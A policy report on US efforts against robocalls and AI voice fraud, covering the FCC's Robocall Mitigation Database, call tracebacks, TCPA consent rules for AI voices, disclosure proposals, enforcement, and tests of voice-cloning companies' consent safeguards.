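### The list of companies that may send calls

The FCC opened the list, called the Robocall Mitigation Database, in April 2021. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that every company that originates, carries or delivers calls on the US network must file an entry. The company must give its business names and address, at least one individual behind it, its role in carrying calls and any recent enforcement action against it over robocalls. It must also upload a plan explaining how it checks its customers and the companies that send it calls. An officer signs the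 filing under penalty of perjury.

A phone company may accept calls directly from another company only if the other company has an entry in the database. When the FCC removes a company, others have two business days to stop taking its calls, except emergency calls. The removed company can't file again unless two FCC bureaus agree.

Getting onto the list is much easier, and takes very little effort according to *Tired of Robocalls?* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement from Oregon's Department of Justice. Companies have uploaded a tax document, general technical background and other irrelevant papers instead of a plan, and one filing contained the personal details of somebody unconnected with the company.

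The FCC can't rely on what companies say about signing calls. In July 2026, companies claimed in 6,689 entries to have fully or partly adopted STIR/SHAKEN, but only 2,143 companies were on the list of those authorised to sign calls. Some of the others may be sharing another company's credentials.

### Checking customers and other phone companies

US rules already require know-your-customer checks. An originating provider must take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop its customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who those customers are. Under a second rule, "know your upstream provider", every phone company must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies handing it calls aren't using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. Both rules leave phone companies a lot of freedom to decide what to check.

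Checking the direct customer may not reveal who is making the calls. Lingo knew Life Corporation, for example, but Steve Kramer was not Lingo's customer. The operator of a voice agent could also register a real business, show genuine identity documents and lie about what the calls are for.

The customer's later behaviour may be more informative. If a supposed dental clinic starts calling thousands of people in forty states, its phone company has good reason to ask questions. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes for Stronger Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls* reports that state attorneys general want long-term monitoring of riskier customers, such as those who buy high-volume services.

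### Following a call back to its source

Phone companies can find the source of a call after it has ended, even if the caller ID was false. For one of the fake Biden calls, a traceback without help from a signature would go like this:

1. The Industry Traceback Group gives the voter's phone company the time of the call, the number dialled and the number displayed.
2. The phone company finds the call in its records and names the company that handed it over. The displayed number was Kathy Sullivan's, but it still helps to identify the call, because the other companies' records should show the same false number.
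3. The group asks the next company the same question, and continues until it reaches Lingo, which names a customer, Life Corporation, instead of another carrier.
4. Investigators ask Life whose calls they were. The trail leads to its sister company, Voice Broadcasting, and then to Voice Broadcasting's client, Kramer.

Each phone company must commit to answering such requests within 24 hours. If a call passed through four companies and each took the full day, reaching the source would take four days. The group took at most ten days to reach Lingo. In July 2026 the FCC asked how long a typical traceback takes and how much faster it would be if every company joined the group's automated system.

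Kramer's calls took about an hour, so even a one-day traceback would have been too late to stop them. Tracebacks are more useful against a phone company that carries illegal calls week after week, because the FCC can then act against it. In June 2026 the FCC removed SK Teleco from the database after the company failed to respond adequately to 16 tracebacks and then ignored an FCC order.

Removal takes time. For most faults in a filing, the FCC sends a notice, then issues an order that gives the company 14 days to fix the problem, and only then removes the entry. For wilful violations, it sends one notice with a 10-day deadline. A separate procedure targets illegal traffic directly, but it takes at least 58 days from the first notice before neighbouring companies must block everything the offender sends them.

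### Have removals reduced illegal calls?

In August 2025, the FCC removed 185 companies in one order and 1,203 in another, which together make up more than nine in ten of its removals since January 2025. It removed them because their filings lacked required information. These figures don't show how many of the companies had carried scam calls, or any calls at all, though a company that fails to describe its safeguards may well be careless about its customers.

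The best before-and-after evidence comes from a smaller campaign by state attorneys general. In August 2025 their joint task force sent warning letters to 37 small phone companies that it accused of letting suspected illegal robocalls onto the network. Larson (2025), in *State announces investigation into major voice service providers*, reports the results the task force announced that December:

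- The FCC's database no longer listed 13 of the companies.
- 19 had stopped appearing in tracebacks.
- At least four had closed the accounts of high-risk customers.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the letters achieved. The FCC's mass removals happened in the same month and may account for some of the 13. The attorneys general treat a company's absence from tracebacks as a sign that it stopped carrying suspected illegal calls, but the traceback group investigates only some calls. The callers may also have moved to another phone company.

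More than a year later, in late October 2026, the FCC ordered six of the 37 to fix their robocall protections or risk losing access to the network, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The task force has also warned four of the country's largest intermediate carriers, which it says keep passing on suspected illegal calls despite years of notices.

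National complaint figures are less helpful. Complaints about unwanted sales calls fell 25% between 2021 and 2024, but we can't attribute the whole fall to the database, because compulsory signing and the database began in the same year. Complaints were also rising again by 2024, and the figures end before the mass removals.

The removal of 1,203 phone companies on 25 August 2025 would make a good test. Companies that run decoy phone numbers to attract robocalls could compare how many scam calls they received in the weeks before and after. A brief drop followed by a recovery would suggest that the callers had found new phone companies.

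### Companies that come back

A company that loses access can return under another name. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The three shared personnel, internet addresses and customers, and they continued to route illegal calls.

The FCC also suspects that some people file "dummy" entries for companies that don't exist. If the FCC removes their real company, they can quickly start sending calls under a spare name. There is no public count of removed companies that have come back this way.

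The FCC has provisionally reinstated some of the companies it removed. In March 2026 it ordered 35 of them to correct their filings or face removal again.

A scammer whose phone company is removed can open an account with another, without having to create a new phone company. The FCC has proposed making removed companies notify their customers so that lawful businesses have time to switch, but the notice would also warn any scammers among those customers.

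Removal also works only if other companies refuse the removed company's calls. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a fine against Voxbeam Telecommunications for carrying calls from a foreign company that was not in the database.

### What the FCC proposed in 2026

Most of the FCC's 2026 measures are proposals. A vote to propose a rule opens it to public comment, and phone companies don't have to follow it until the FCC adopts a final version and the rule takes effect. The table includes one binding order from December 2025 for comparison.

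| Date | Measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Certification duties for internet phone companies that got numbers directly before August 2024 | Adopted |
| March 2026 | Stricter certification and disclosure for all companies that obtain phone numbers, including through resellers | Proposed |
| April 2026 | Specific requirements to identify customers and verify the information they give | Proposed |
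| May 2026 (FCC 26-32) | Specific checks on upstream providers, and stricter attestation | Proposed |
| July 2026 (FCC 26-49) | Tougher entry to the database and faster removal | Proposed |
| 19 November 2026 | No direct access to US phone numbers for certain Chinese carriers | Adopted |

The March proposal concerns the rented numbers that scammers can use instead of spoofing. CyberScoop's *FCC pushes new rules to crack down on robocallers, foreign call centers* reports that all three commissioners supported it. The proposal targets, among other things, the rapid turnover of resold numbers. Tighter control of numbers could also affect the ATHR kit, because its operator still needs a number for victims to call.

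The FCC's May proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), would replace the loose duty to know upstream providers with specific duties. A phone company would have to collect and verify information about each upstream provider, check that the provider complies with FCC rules, monitor its traffic, and cut it off if it is a likely source of illegal calls. A company that failed to follow these rules would face a base fine of $2,500 per call. The proposal would also define the A, B and C attestation levels in FCC rules instead of leaving the definitions to the industry's standard.

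Under the July proposal, an entry would not count until the FCC had accepted and published it. The FCC would have explicit power to hold back suspicious filings, such as those from a new company with the same address or owner as a removed company. For serious violations, the deadline before removal would shrink from 10 days to five. The FCC also asked whether to ban individuals from running phone companies after serious misconduct, which would make it harder for them to return under a new company name.

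This proposal could affect companies that sell voice agents. The FCC believes that dialling platforms, cloud services and call centres already count as voice providers if they supply calls using US numbers, whatever they call themselves. If so, an agent platform that includes a phone line in its product would probably need its own entry in the database. The FCC has investigated one calling platform, Voximplant, over its compliance with the robocall rules. The company settled in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FCC and 49 State Attorneys General Dial Up Attention on Robocall Compliance* (2026).

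### Small companies and lawful callers

Stricter screening would cost honest companies money. The FCC is considering independent audits and asked what it would cost small and rural phone companies to check the database regularly. It also asked whether companies should have to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if, for example, the company fails to pay a court-ordered fine. Banks would investigate applicants before making that promise, and a company removed from the database would need a new letter to return under another name.

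A large carrier could get a letter of credit easily, but a small one might struggle. The FCC suggested exempting companies that have operated for three years. That would spare most established small businesses, though a patient fraudster could set up companies now and use them once they qualify.

The attorneys general oppose exempting small companies from customer checks. They argue that small providers often carry illegal calls and that weaker rules would attract more of them. This is a fair argument against a complete exemption, but the FCC could match the checks to the number of calls a company handles. A rural phone company with a few hundred households poses less risk than a new internet provider that sends millions of calls a day.

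Mistakes would also hurt lawful callers. If the FCC removes a phone company that serves both scammers and a medical practice, the practice can't call its patients until it finds another provider. Automatic screening could wrongly flag companies that share an office building or a supplier, or that have similar names.

In November 2026, 49 attorneys general from states and territories urged the FCC to go further by vetting all the information in a phone company's filing before the company can send calls, requiring evidence that the company is solvent, and publishing the old filings of removed companies. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, complained that it was "too easy" for a shady phone company to get in and to return after removal.

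The attorneys general have made similar complaints before. *Bipartisan Coalition of 47 Attorneys General Call on the FCC* (2024), from their national association, NAAG, described the database as effectively an unmonitored loophole. In their comments, the attorneys general pointed to false contact details and blank plans, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AG Coalition Urges the FCC to Close Robocall Loophole*.

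The case for checking phone companies before admitting them is strong. Wrongly delaying a new company does less harm than wrongly removing one that already has thousands of customers, so the FCC can be stricter at the start. The main difficulty is staffing, because the database has more than 11,000 entries, which companies constantly update, and a proper review needs both analysts and lawyers. The FCC has approved a $100 filing fee, which was not yet in force in July 2026, but the money will go to the Treasury and the FCC can't spend it unless Congress agrees.

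### Calls from abroad

The FCC has little direct power over a phone company in another country, so it regulates the US company that accepts the foreign company's calls. If those calls display US numbers, the foreign company must be in the database, although it doesn't have to sign the calls. The FCC has proposed extending the database requirement to calls displaying any number.

The FCC believes some foreign companies rent a server or a shared address in the United States to pass as American. Its May proposal would treat any company formed abroad as foreign, even if it has a US office. But someone abroad could still form a company in the United States, so the FCC is also asking whether to require details of foreign owners and parent companies.

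On 19 November 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting US phone numbers directly, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). The decision also restricts internet phone companies that use equipment from suppliers such as Huawei and ZTE, according to 720 The Voice's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026). The FCC is still deciding whether to revoke existing permissions for companies it considers a security risk.

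FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the vote as both a security measure and a defence against illegal robocallers. The ban will probably do little about robocalls, because it covers direct access to numbers, while most of the FCC's robocall investigations have involved resold numbers.

Removal from the database would have a greater effect, because US companies could no longer accept calls directly from the carriers. In December 2025 the FCC ordered the Hong Kong businesses of all three carriers to explain why they should stay in the database. The FCC (2026) said in April that it was also considering a wider restriction, which would stop US carriers from connecting with companies on its national security list unless those companies had its authorisation.

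Britain has tried a simpler rule for foreign calls. In 2022 its regulator, Ofcom, strengthened its guidance that phone companies should block calls from abroad that display a British landline number, except for legitimate uses such as a British firm's overseas call centre. A landline stays in one place, so such a call is suspicious whatever the caller says. The phone company TalkTalk adopted the measure early and reported a 65% fall in complaints about scam calls.

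That is a large fall, but it comes from one company's own complaint figures, and other changes may have contributed. Mobile numbers are harder to block because a British traveller can lawfully call home from Spain and display a British mobile number. A scammer can also avoid the block by renting a number from a British provider and starting the call inside the country.

The rule would be harder to copy in the United States because the country shares the +1 code with Canada and much of the Caribbean, and many American businesses use foreign call centres that display US numbers. A block would need a reliable list of those businesses, and the FCC would again have to decide who belongs on a list and verify their claims.

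## What does the law forbid, and has it deterred anyone?

US law lets an AI voice agent call anyone who has agreed to such a call, but usually forbids it to call a mobile phone without that agreement. The rule comes from the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). It restrains businesses and political groups that want to stay within the law, but there is little sign that it deters fraudsters, who are already committing a more serious crime and from whom penalties are hard to collect.

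### Consent, and $500 a call

The TCPA, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, prohibits using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones, except in emergencies or when the person called has given "prior express consent". A separate clause covers home landlines, where the FCC can exempt more kinds of call, including non-commercial ones. The law also applies to callers abroad who phone someone in the United States.

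The consent a caller needs depends on the purpose of the call. The FCC has long held that a patient who gives a clinic a mobile number has agreed to calls about appointments. But to advertise teeth whitening in a synthetic voice, the clinic needs the patient's written agreement under FCC rules.

The offence is using the voice without consent, so nobody has to prove that the call was deceptive or caused the recipient any loss. Three kinds of plaintiff or regulator can take action against it.

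| Who can act | What they can get |
|---|---|
| The person called | A court order to stop the calls, and $500 per violation or the actual loss if that is greater. A court can triple the sum if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully |
| A state, for its residents | Similar orders and sums, where there is a pattern of illegal calls |
| The FCC | A fine, with up to $10,000 extra for an intentional violation |

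Large callers have reason to fear these sums. A company that makes 10,000 calls without consent could owe $5 million, or $15 million if it did so knowingly, and recipients can combine their claims in a class action.

Some phone scams fall outside the TCPA altogether. Its restriction on artificial voices doesn't cover a fraudster who dials by hand and speaks in their own voice. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) also explains that the restriction covers only outgoing calls, not technology that answers incoming ones. It therefore wouldn't apply to the AI agent in the ATHR kit, which answers calls from victims.

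### What the FCC decided in February 2024

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that "artificial" voices include AI-generated ones. Its announcement was headlined "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal" (FCC, 2024), and many news reports called the ruling a ban.

Calls in AI voices remained legal after the FCC's 2024 ruling. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a note from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that they would face the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls, not a ban. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) makes the same point. A company with the right kind of consent could still use a voice agent.

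Only Congress can add a new offence to the TCPA, but the FCC can interpret the law's existing wording. Because the decision was an interpretation, it could take effect at once, whereas a new rule would have needed a formal proposal and public comment. It also implies that, in the FCC's view, calls using AI voices without consent had been illegal all along.

The ruling made less difference to calls like Steve Kramer's than its timing suggests, because his message was a recording and so used a "prerecorded voice" however he had produced it. The ruling mattered more for AI agents that generate each sentence during the call. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the restrictions apply even when a human "live agent" on the call controls the artificial voice.

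The FCC also promised state attorneys general "new tools" against voice-cloning scams. This overstated the change, because federal law already allowed states to sue over a pattern of illegal robocalls. States no longer had to argue in each case about whether an AI voice counts as artificial, but they lost some of that advantage 16 months later.

### Is a conversational agent's voice "artificial"?

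In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a TCPA case about unwanted faxes. Many federal district courts had treated the FCC's formal interpretations of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that district judges must interpret the statute themselves and give the agency's view only "appropriate respect", as TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* puts it. A company sued over an AI agent can now argue that the FCC misread the statute in 2024.

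Half of that argument is quite good, because an agent composes its replies during the conversation and so doesn't play a "prerecorded" message in the usual sense. TCPAWorld, a legal blog, accepts this as plausible. But the company would also have to show that the voice isn't "artificial".

It could argue that Congress in 1991 was worried about machines that played a message and could not listen, while a modern agent can answer a question, apologise and hang up when asked, much as a human caller would. The clause on landlines supports this a little, because it covers a voice used "to deliver a message", which sounds like one-way communication, but the clause on mobile phones doesn't contain those words.

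AI-generated voices probably count as "artificial" under the law, because Congress wrote "artificial *or* prerecorded". "Artificial" ought to cover something that "prerecorded" does not, and speech that a machine generates during the call is the obvious candidate. TCPAWorld reaches the same conclusion by arguing that nobody will persuade a judge that something called artificial intelligence is not artificial. The name is a poor reason, because the law concerns the voice and not the intelligence behind it. If a human read a language model's replies aloud, the voice would be natural.

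Live voice conversion is a harder case because a person is speaking and software changes only the sound of their voice. The FCC's remark about live agents seems to cover this, but a judge is free to disagree and might consider it a disguised human voice rather than an artificial one.

The TCPA's consent requirement depends heavily on whether an AI agent's voice counts as "artificial". The law's other trigger is the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system", which it defines as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that works through a list of named customers may not use one. If its voice were not artificial either, this part of the law would let the company phone all of them without consent.

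No court seems to have decided the question yet. Some judges have stopped following the FCC on other parts of the TCPA. Faegre Drinker's *The Death of Deference?* (2026) describes a split over whether a text message is a "telephone call" under the do-not-call rules. Appeals from both sides were still undecided in March 2026. The rule that telemarketers need *written* consent looks more vulnerable than the ruling on AI voices, because the statute requires only "prior express consent" and the FCC added the writing requirement.

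### The proposal to make callers disclose AI

People who consent to automated calls may not expect an AI agent that can converse. Someone who agreed to such calls from a pharmacy in 2015, for example, probably expected a recording. In August 2024 the FCC therefore proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of every call and to warn people, when asking for consent, that it might cover AI calls. Existing rules require automated callers to identify themselves but not to disclose the technology they use.

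The FCC asked whether a special tone would work better than a spoken notice. It also proposed an exemption so that people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice on the phone would not need consent to call someone.

The proposed definition covered any call that used "computational technology or other machine learning" to produce an artificial voice. That could include a school's snow-day message read aloud by ordinary software, and the FCC itself asked whether the definition was too broad.

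All five commissioners voted for the proposal, including Brendan Carr, who is now chairman. Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024) reports that industry groups wanted no new rules, while consumer groups wanted disclosure for the calls most likely to confuse people. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) objected that the rule would burden protected speech and still miss the deceptive calls. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* quotes the association's concern that a voter "may have already hung up" before the notice ended.

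The worry about hang-ups is realistic, since the AI caller in the loan-renewal experiment did far worse after disclosing that it was an AI. But a person who hangs up on learning that the caller is a machine is using the disclosure as the FCC intended, so hang-ups are a drawback for callers and not really an objection to the rule.

The point about deceptive callers is more serious, since a scammer will leave the notice out. Disclosure might even help scammers a little, because if every honest agent announced itself, people could come to assume that a voice without an announcement was human. The rule would change only the callers between honest agents and scammers, such as a real company whose AI sales agent has a human name and a convincing laugh, because they have an address and a regulator can find them.

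More than two years later, the FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. It has shifted its focus to the phone companies. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) argued that some originating providers were not doing enough to vet their customers.

### Political calls without consent

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to loosen the consent rule for political calls. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the change would let callers use an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, for non-commercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. It would apply to political callers in general, not only to the Club for Growth.

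The group proposed the conditions that already apply to non-commercial recorded calls to landlines. A caller could ring the same line at most three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list. Non-commercial recorded calls to landlines have been exempt from the consent rule since 1992, according to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

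The strongest part of the Club for Growth's petition is its comparison with landlines. It is odd that a campaign may play a message to a landline but not to a mobile. The group also wants to reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and voice agents could plausibly help with both.

Its president, David McIntosh, instead compares political calls to calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments. In ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), he asks for the same treatment and argues that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as strongly as those calls. But people who get a delivery call have usually ordered something and want to know where it is, while voters haven't asked a political committee to call them.

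The Supreme Court heard a similar free-speech argument in 2020, when the AAPC asked it to strike down the restriction on robocalls to mobile phones. The Court agreed that Congress had wrongly favoured one kind of speech by exempting calls to collect government debts. It removed that exemption but kept the restriction, so political callers gained nothing. If the FCC's existing exemptions for deliveries and banks are unfair to political speech, a court could likewise remove them and keep the restriction.

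Opponents think the limit of three calls would do very little. Rouzer describes consumer lawyers' objection that the limit applies to each caller, and there are many committees, campaigns and non-profits. Twenty groups that each used their full allowance could ring the same voter 60 times in a month. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, so a voter who asked in late October could keep getting calls for most of the remaining campaign.

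EPIC, a privacy group, argued that there is no workable definition of the calls the exemption would cover. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice.

The petition would remove only the need for consent, so some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply in Schumer's example. But those laws are harder to enforce, as Kramer's acquittal showed, and lack of consent is one of the few things a plaintiff can easily prove about a deceptive call. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that granting the petition could weaken a major deterrent.

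The FCC had not ruled when reply comments closed on 19 October, and EPIC was still urging it to refuse on 30 October, four days before the election. According to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026), an FCC spokesperson told Al Jazeera that the agency had no plans to move towards an order and that asking for comments was routine. The FCC does not seem to have ruled since, so the consent rule still applies to political calls.

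The same FCC notice asked about a petition with the opposite aim. Joe Shields wants the FCC to treat a texting system as an autodialer if a person only clicks "send" on thousands of messages an hour. That change could affect campaigns that chose texts over calls in 2026.

### Impersonation and disclosure laws

The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule is closer to what phone scammers do. Since April 2024 it has prohibited people from posing as a business or a government agency, and it lets the FTC ask a federal court for refunds and for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule applies whether the voice is human, cloned or stock.

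The FTC's rule does not cover callers who impersonate individuals, such as a victim's daughter. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to them. The proposal would also have made companies liable for supplying tools that they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for illegal impersonation, which could have included careless voice-cloning companies. The FTC does not appear to have finalized the extension.

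Some states have gone further on disclosure. Since January 2025, California has required callers who play prerecorded messages to tell people if AI generated the voice. The law's wording fits recorded messages better than AI voice agents. EconoTimes reports that Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws in 2026 requiring disclosure in certain AI-generated campaign communications.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies an AI system meant to talk to people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Whoever uses a deepfake, which includes a cloned voice, must disclose that it is artificial. Both duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for another duty in the same article, to mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it, but not for these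 two.

Putting part of the duty on the supplier improves on the FCC's approach, because a ready-made agent rented by a scammer might identify itself as AI whatever its instructions say. But a scammer who assembles an agent from free parts can leave the announcement out, and four months is too short to tell how closely anyone is following the law.

### Fines imposed and fines paid

The best-known figures on collection date from 2019, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the FCC had ordered robocallers and telemarketers to pay $208.4 million since 2015 and the government had collected $6,790, or about 0.003%. The FTC had collected $121 million out of $1.5 billion, or 8%.

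No comparable total for recent years seems to be public. Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC's New 'Robocall Plan' Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026) still accuses the government of refusing to collect fines from big companies, but gives no figure. The obstacles to collection haven't changed much. The Justice Department has to sue before anyone must pay, and by then the offender may be abroad, or the company that made the calls may have no money.

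In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman had robocalls sent to tens of thousands of people in mostly Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA in 2023, and they also faced criminal charges. This did not deter Kramer, an experienced political professional, from ordering his calls the following January, though his case doesn't show how many others were deterred.

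Phone companies are more likely to pay, as Lingo agreed to do over the Biden calls. The FCC called Lingo's compliance plan the "first of its kind", according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. Earlier warnings had not kept the companies out of trouble. Fortune (2024) reports that the FCC had cited Life Corporation in 2003 for illegal recorded advertisements, but a citation that old is weak evidence about deterrence. The attorneys general's task force had recently linked Lingo to 61 suspected illegal calls from overseas, which is stronger evidence.

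We can estimate how much enforcement would be enough from the cost example for scam calls, in which the agent made a profit of $2.20 per conversation. If its operator expected to pay $500 for one conversation in every 200, the average cost would be $2.50 and the business would lose money. A $500 penalty is therefore large enough, even if the chance of paying it is fairly low. But at the FCC's 2019 rate of collection, the expected cost would be less than two cents per conversation, even if the FCC fined the operator $500 for every one.

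### Who obeys the consent rule

The Club for Growth's petition asking the FCC to waive the consent rule is some of the best evidence that the law deters anyone. An organisation willing to ignore the rule would not have spent money on the petition. Groups like this have reason to comply because they are identifiable, have money and lawyers, and want to keep operating after the election.

A fraudster has none of those reasons to comply. Wire fraud, the federal crime that covers most phone scams, carries up to 20 years in prison, and someone who accepts that risk will not ask for consent. The caller who faked the kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter took several times as much from her as he would owe under the TCPA. If the sobbing voice on the call was synthetic or recorded, he probably owes her $500, or $1,500 because he acted knowingly.

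Stricter rules on consent or disclosure can therefore burden the clinic without affecting the scammer. That isn't a reason to abolish them. People have a fair interest in not getting automated calls all day, even legitimate ones, and Congress was trying to protect that interest in 1991.

The consent rule also gives phone companies a way to act against suspected fraud without proving it. A phone company has to keep illegal calls off its network, but it usually can't tell whether a particular caller is lying. It can, however, ask a customer who sends 50,000 calls in a synthetic voice to show that the recipients agreed to them. If the customer can't, the calls are illegal whatever the message was, and the company has grounds to cut the customer off.

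A political exemption would weaken that test. Under the Club for Growth's proposal, criminals posing as a campaign, like those in the FBI's October warning, could tell the phone company that their calls were political and needed no consent. The company would then have to work out whether the campaign was real.

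## What do voice and agent companies do to prevent misuse?

Companies that sell synthetic voices could stop some frauds before a call is made. Safeguards include asking for proof of consent before cloning a voice, refusing to imitate famous people, checking who customers are and banning those who break the rules. Outsiders have tested only some of these, mainly those against cloning without consent, and most of the products they tested did little to prevent it.

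### Proof of consent

The weakest check is a box that customers tick to confirm that they have the right to clone a voice. It stops only people who are unwilling to lie. It is more useful after someone misuses a voice, because a customer who ticked it falsely has broken the contract, so the company can close the account without proving fraud.

A stronger check requires the person whose voice will be cloned to give consent aloud. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a design in which a language model writes two new sentences for each session. One states that the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model that will do it, and the other contains a wide range of speech sounds. The speaker reads both aloud, and the recording becomes the sample for the clone, so the sample includes the speaker's consent.

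A check that requires users to read a phrase aloud would take most honest users a minute at most, but some of the best uses of voice cloning are for people who can't read a sentence aloud. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes a young patient who lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Doctors recreated the patient's voice from a video made for a school project. The patient would have failed a strict phrase check, so a company needs another procedure for such cases and staff to run it.

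A consent phrase also shows only that the speaker agreed to the cloning. It doesn't limit what the customer has the clone say later.

### Six products tested in 2025

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a study of six voice-cloning services. Brookman (2025) described the study to a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The researchers chose free or cheap services that took different precautions, then tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available recordings. They succeeded easily with four of the six. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, they also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which not all of the companies answered.

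The table combines Brookman's account with prices reported by NBC Miami.

| Service | Evidence of consent | Price of a clone | Name or email enough for an account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descript | A specific spoken statement | Free | Yes |
| Resemble AI | A phrase recorded live | $1 | No |
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar | $5 | No |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar | Free | Yes |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar | Free | Yes |
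| Speechify | Ticked box or similar | Free | Yes |

Of the six companies, only Descript and Resemble AI asked for more than the customer's word about consent. NBC Miami reports that the researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check, and it describes only Descript's safeguard as "somewhat effective". But Descript asked for very little information about the customer, while ElevenLabs took a payment but accepted the customer's word about consent. None of the six combined a working consent check with a payment that might help to identify the customer.

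The study was small, and it didn't test whether the services block famous voices, because the voice it used was not a public figure's. It focused on whether the researchers could make a clone, so it can't show whether a company would have noticed a customer using one in a scam.

### What has changed since

Speechify has added safeguards, but they did not stop the next testers, UCLA law students who prepared the *Draft Complaint* (2026) for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. In July 2026 the federation asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. By then the company showed customers a script to read aloud before cloning a voice, and its Studio product offered cloning only on paid plans. It still used a tick box, and customers needed only an email address to open an account.

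The students cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure. They allege that Speechify did nothing to verify consent, and that the script is deceptive because it leads people to assume the company checks. Their account presents one side's case and was written to persuade regulators, but it describes what they entered and links to a recording of one result, so Speechify or a regulator could check it.

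ElevenLabs responded to the Consumer Reports study by pointing to its existing safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Hi mom its me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*, these included customer screening, a voice check and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. In *Safety*, its current account of its precautions, ElevenLabs promises "technological verification" for its Professional Voice Cloning tool but mentions no such check for its quicker form of cloning, so the gap that Consumer Reports found may still exist.

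### Blocked voices

A company can keep a list of prominent people and refuse to create any voice that sounds too much like one of them. ElevenLabs calls these "no-go voices". The restriction inconveniences satirists and documentary makers, and could affect people whose natural voices resemble a listed person's. It also hinders authorised cloning: the Indian politicians who had their own voices cloned for campaign calls would have needed an exemption, and the company would have had to check that the request came from them.

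In January 2024, Paul Carpenter used ElevenLabs to make a recording for Steve Kramer that imitated Biden's voice. A block on Biden's voice could have prevented this. ElevenLabs banned the account afterwards and changed its policy on public figures the following month, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott’s AI voice speaking*.

Outside tests suggest such blocks have been patchy across the industry. That May, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) examined popular cloning tools, and Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported that some still let users impersonate political leaders. Two years later, the UCLA students used Speechify to clone Biden's voice from a speech and deliver the New Hampshire message, which shows that Speechify had no effective block even on the most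 notorious example.

A list of protected voices can't cover everyone. If the voice Deborah Del Mastro heard was a clone of her daughter's, it belonged to a private person whom no company would have thought to include. To cover private individuals, a company would have to collect voice samples from millions of people, which would create a new risk.

### Payment and identity

Consumer Reports recommends that companies collect credit card details as well as names and email addresses, so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. Honest users lose some privacy, and people without a card may lose access. A customer can also give a real name and lie about what the voice is for, which is a weakness of phone companies' checks too.

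ElevenLabs stopped offering custom voices to free users in February 2023, after users of the message board 4chan shared imitations of celebrities such as Emma Watson (Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023)). Less than a year later, Carpenter used ElevenLabs' software to imitate Biden.

Price deters pranksters more than professional scammers. Speechify's cheapest plan with voice cloning costs $19 a month, but the UCLA students say the company charges for a full year upfront, or $228. That would put off most teenagers planning a prank. A professional scammer who takes $500 from each victim, as in the earlier cost example, would recover the fee from the first victim.

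### Checking the words

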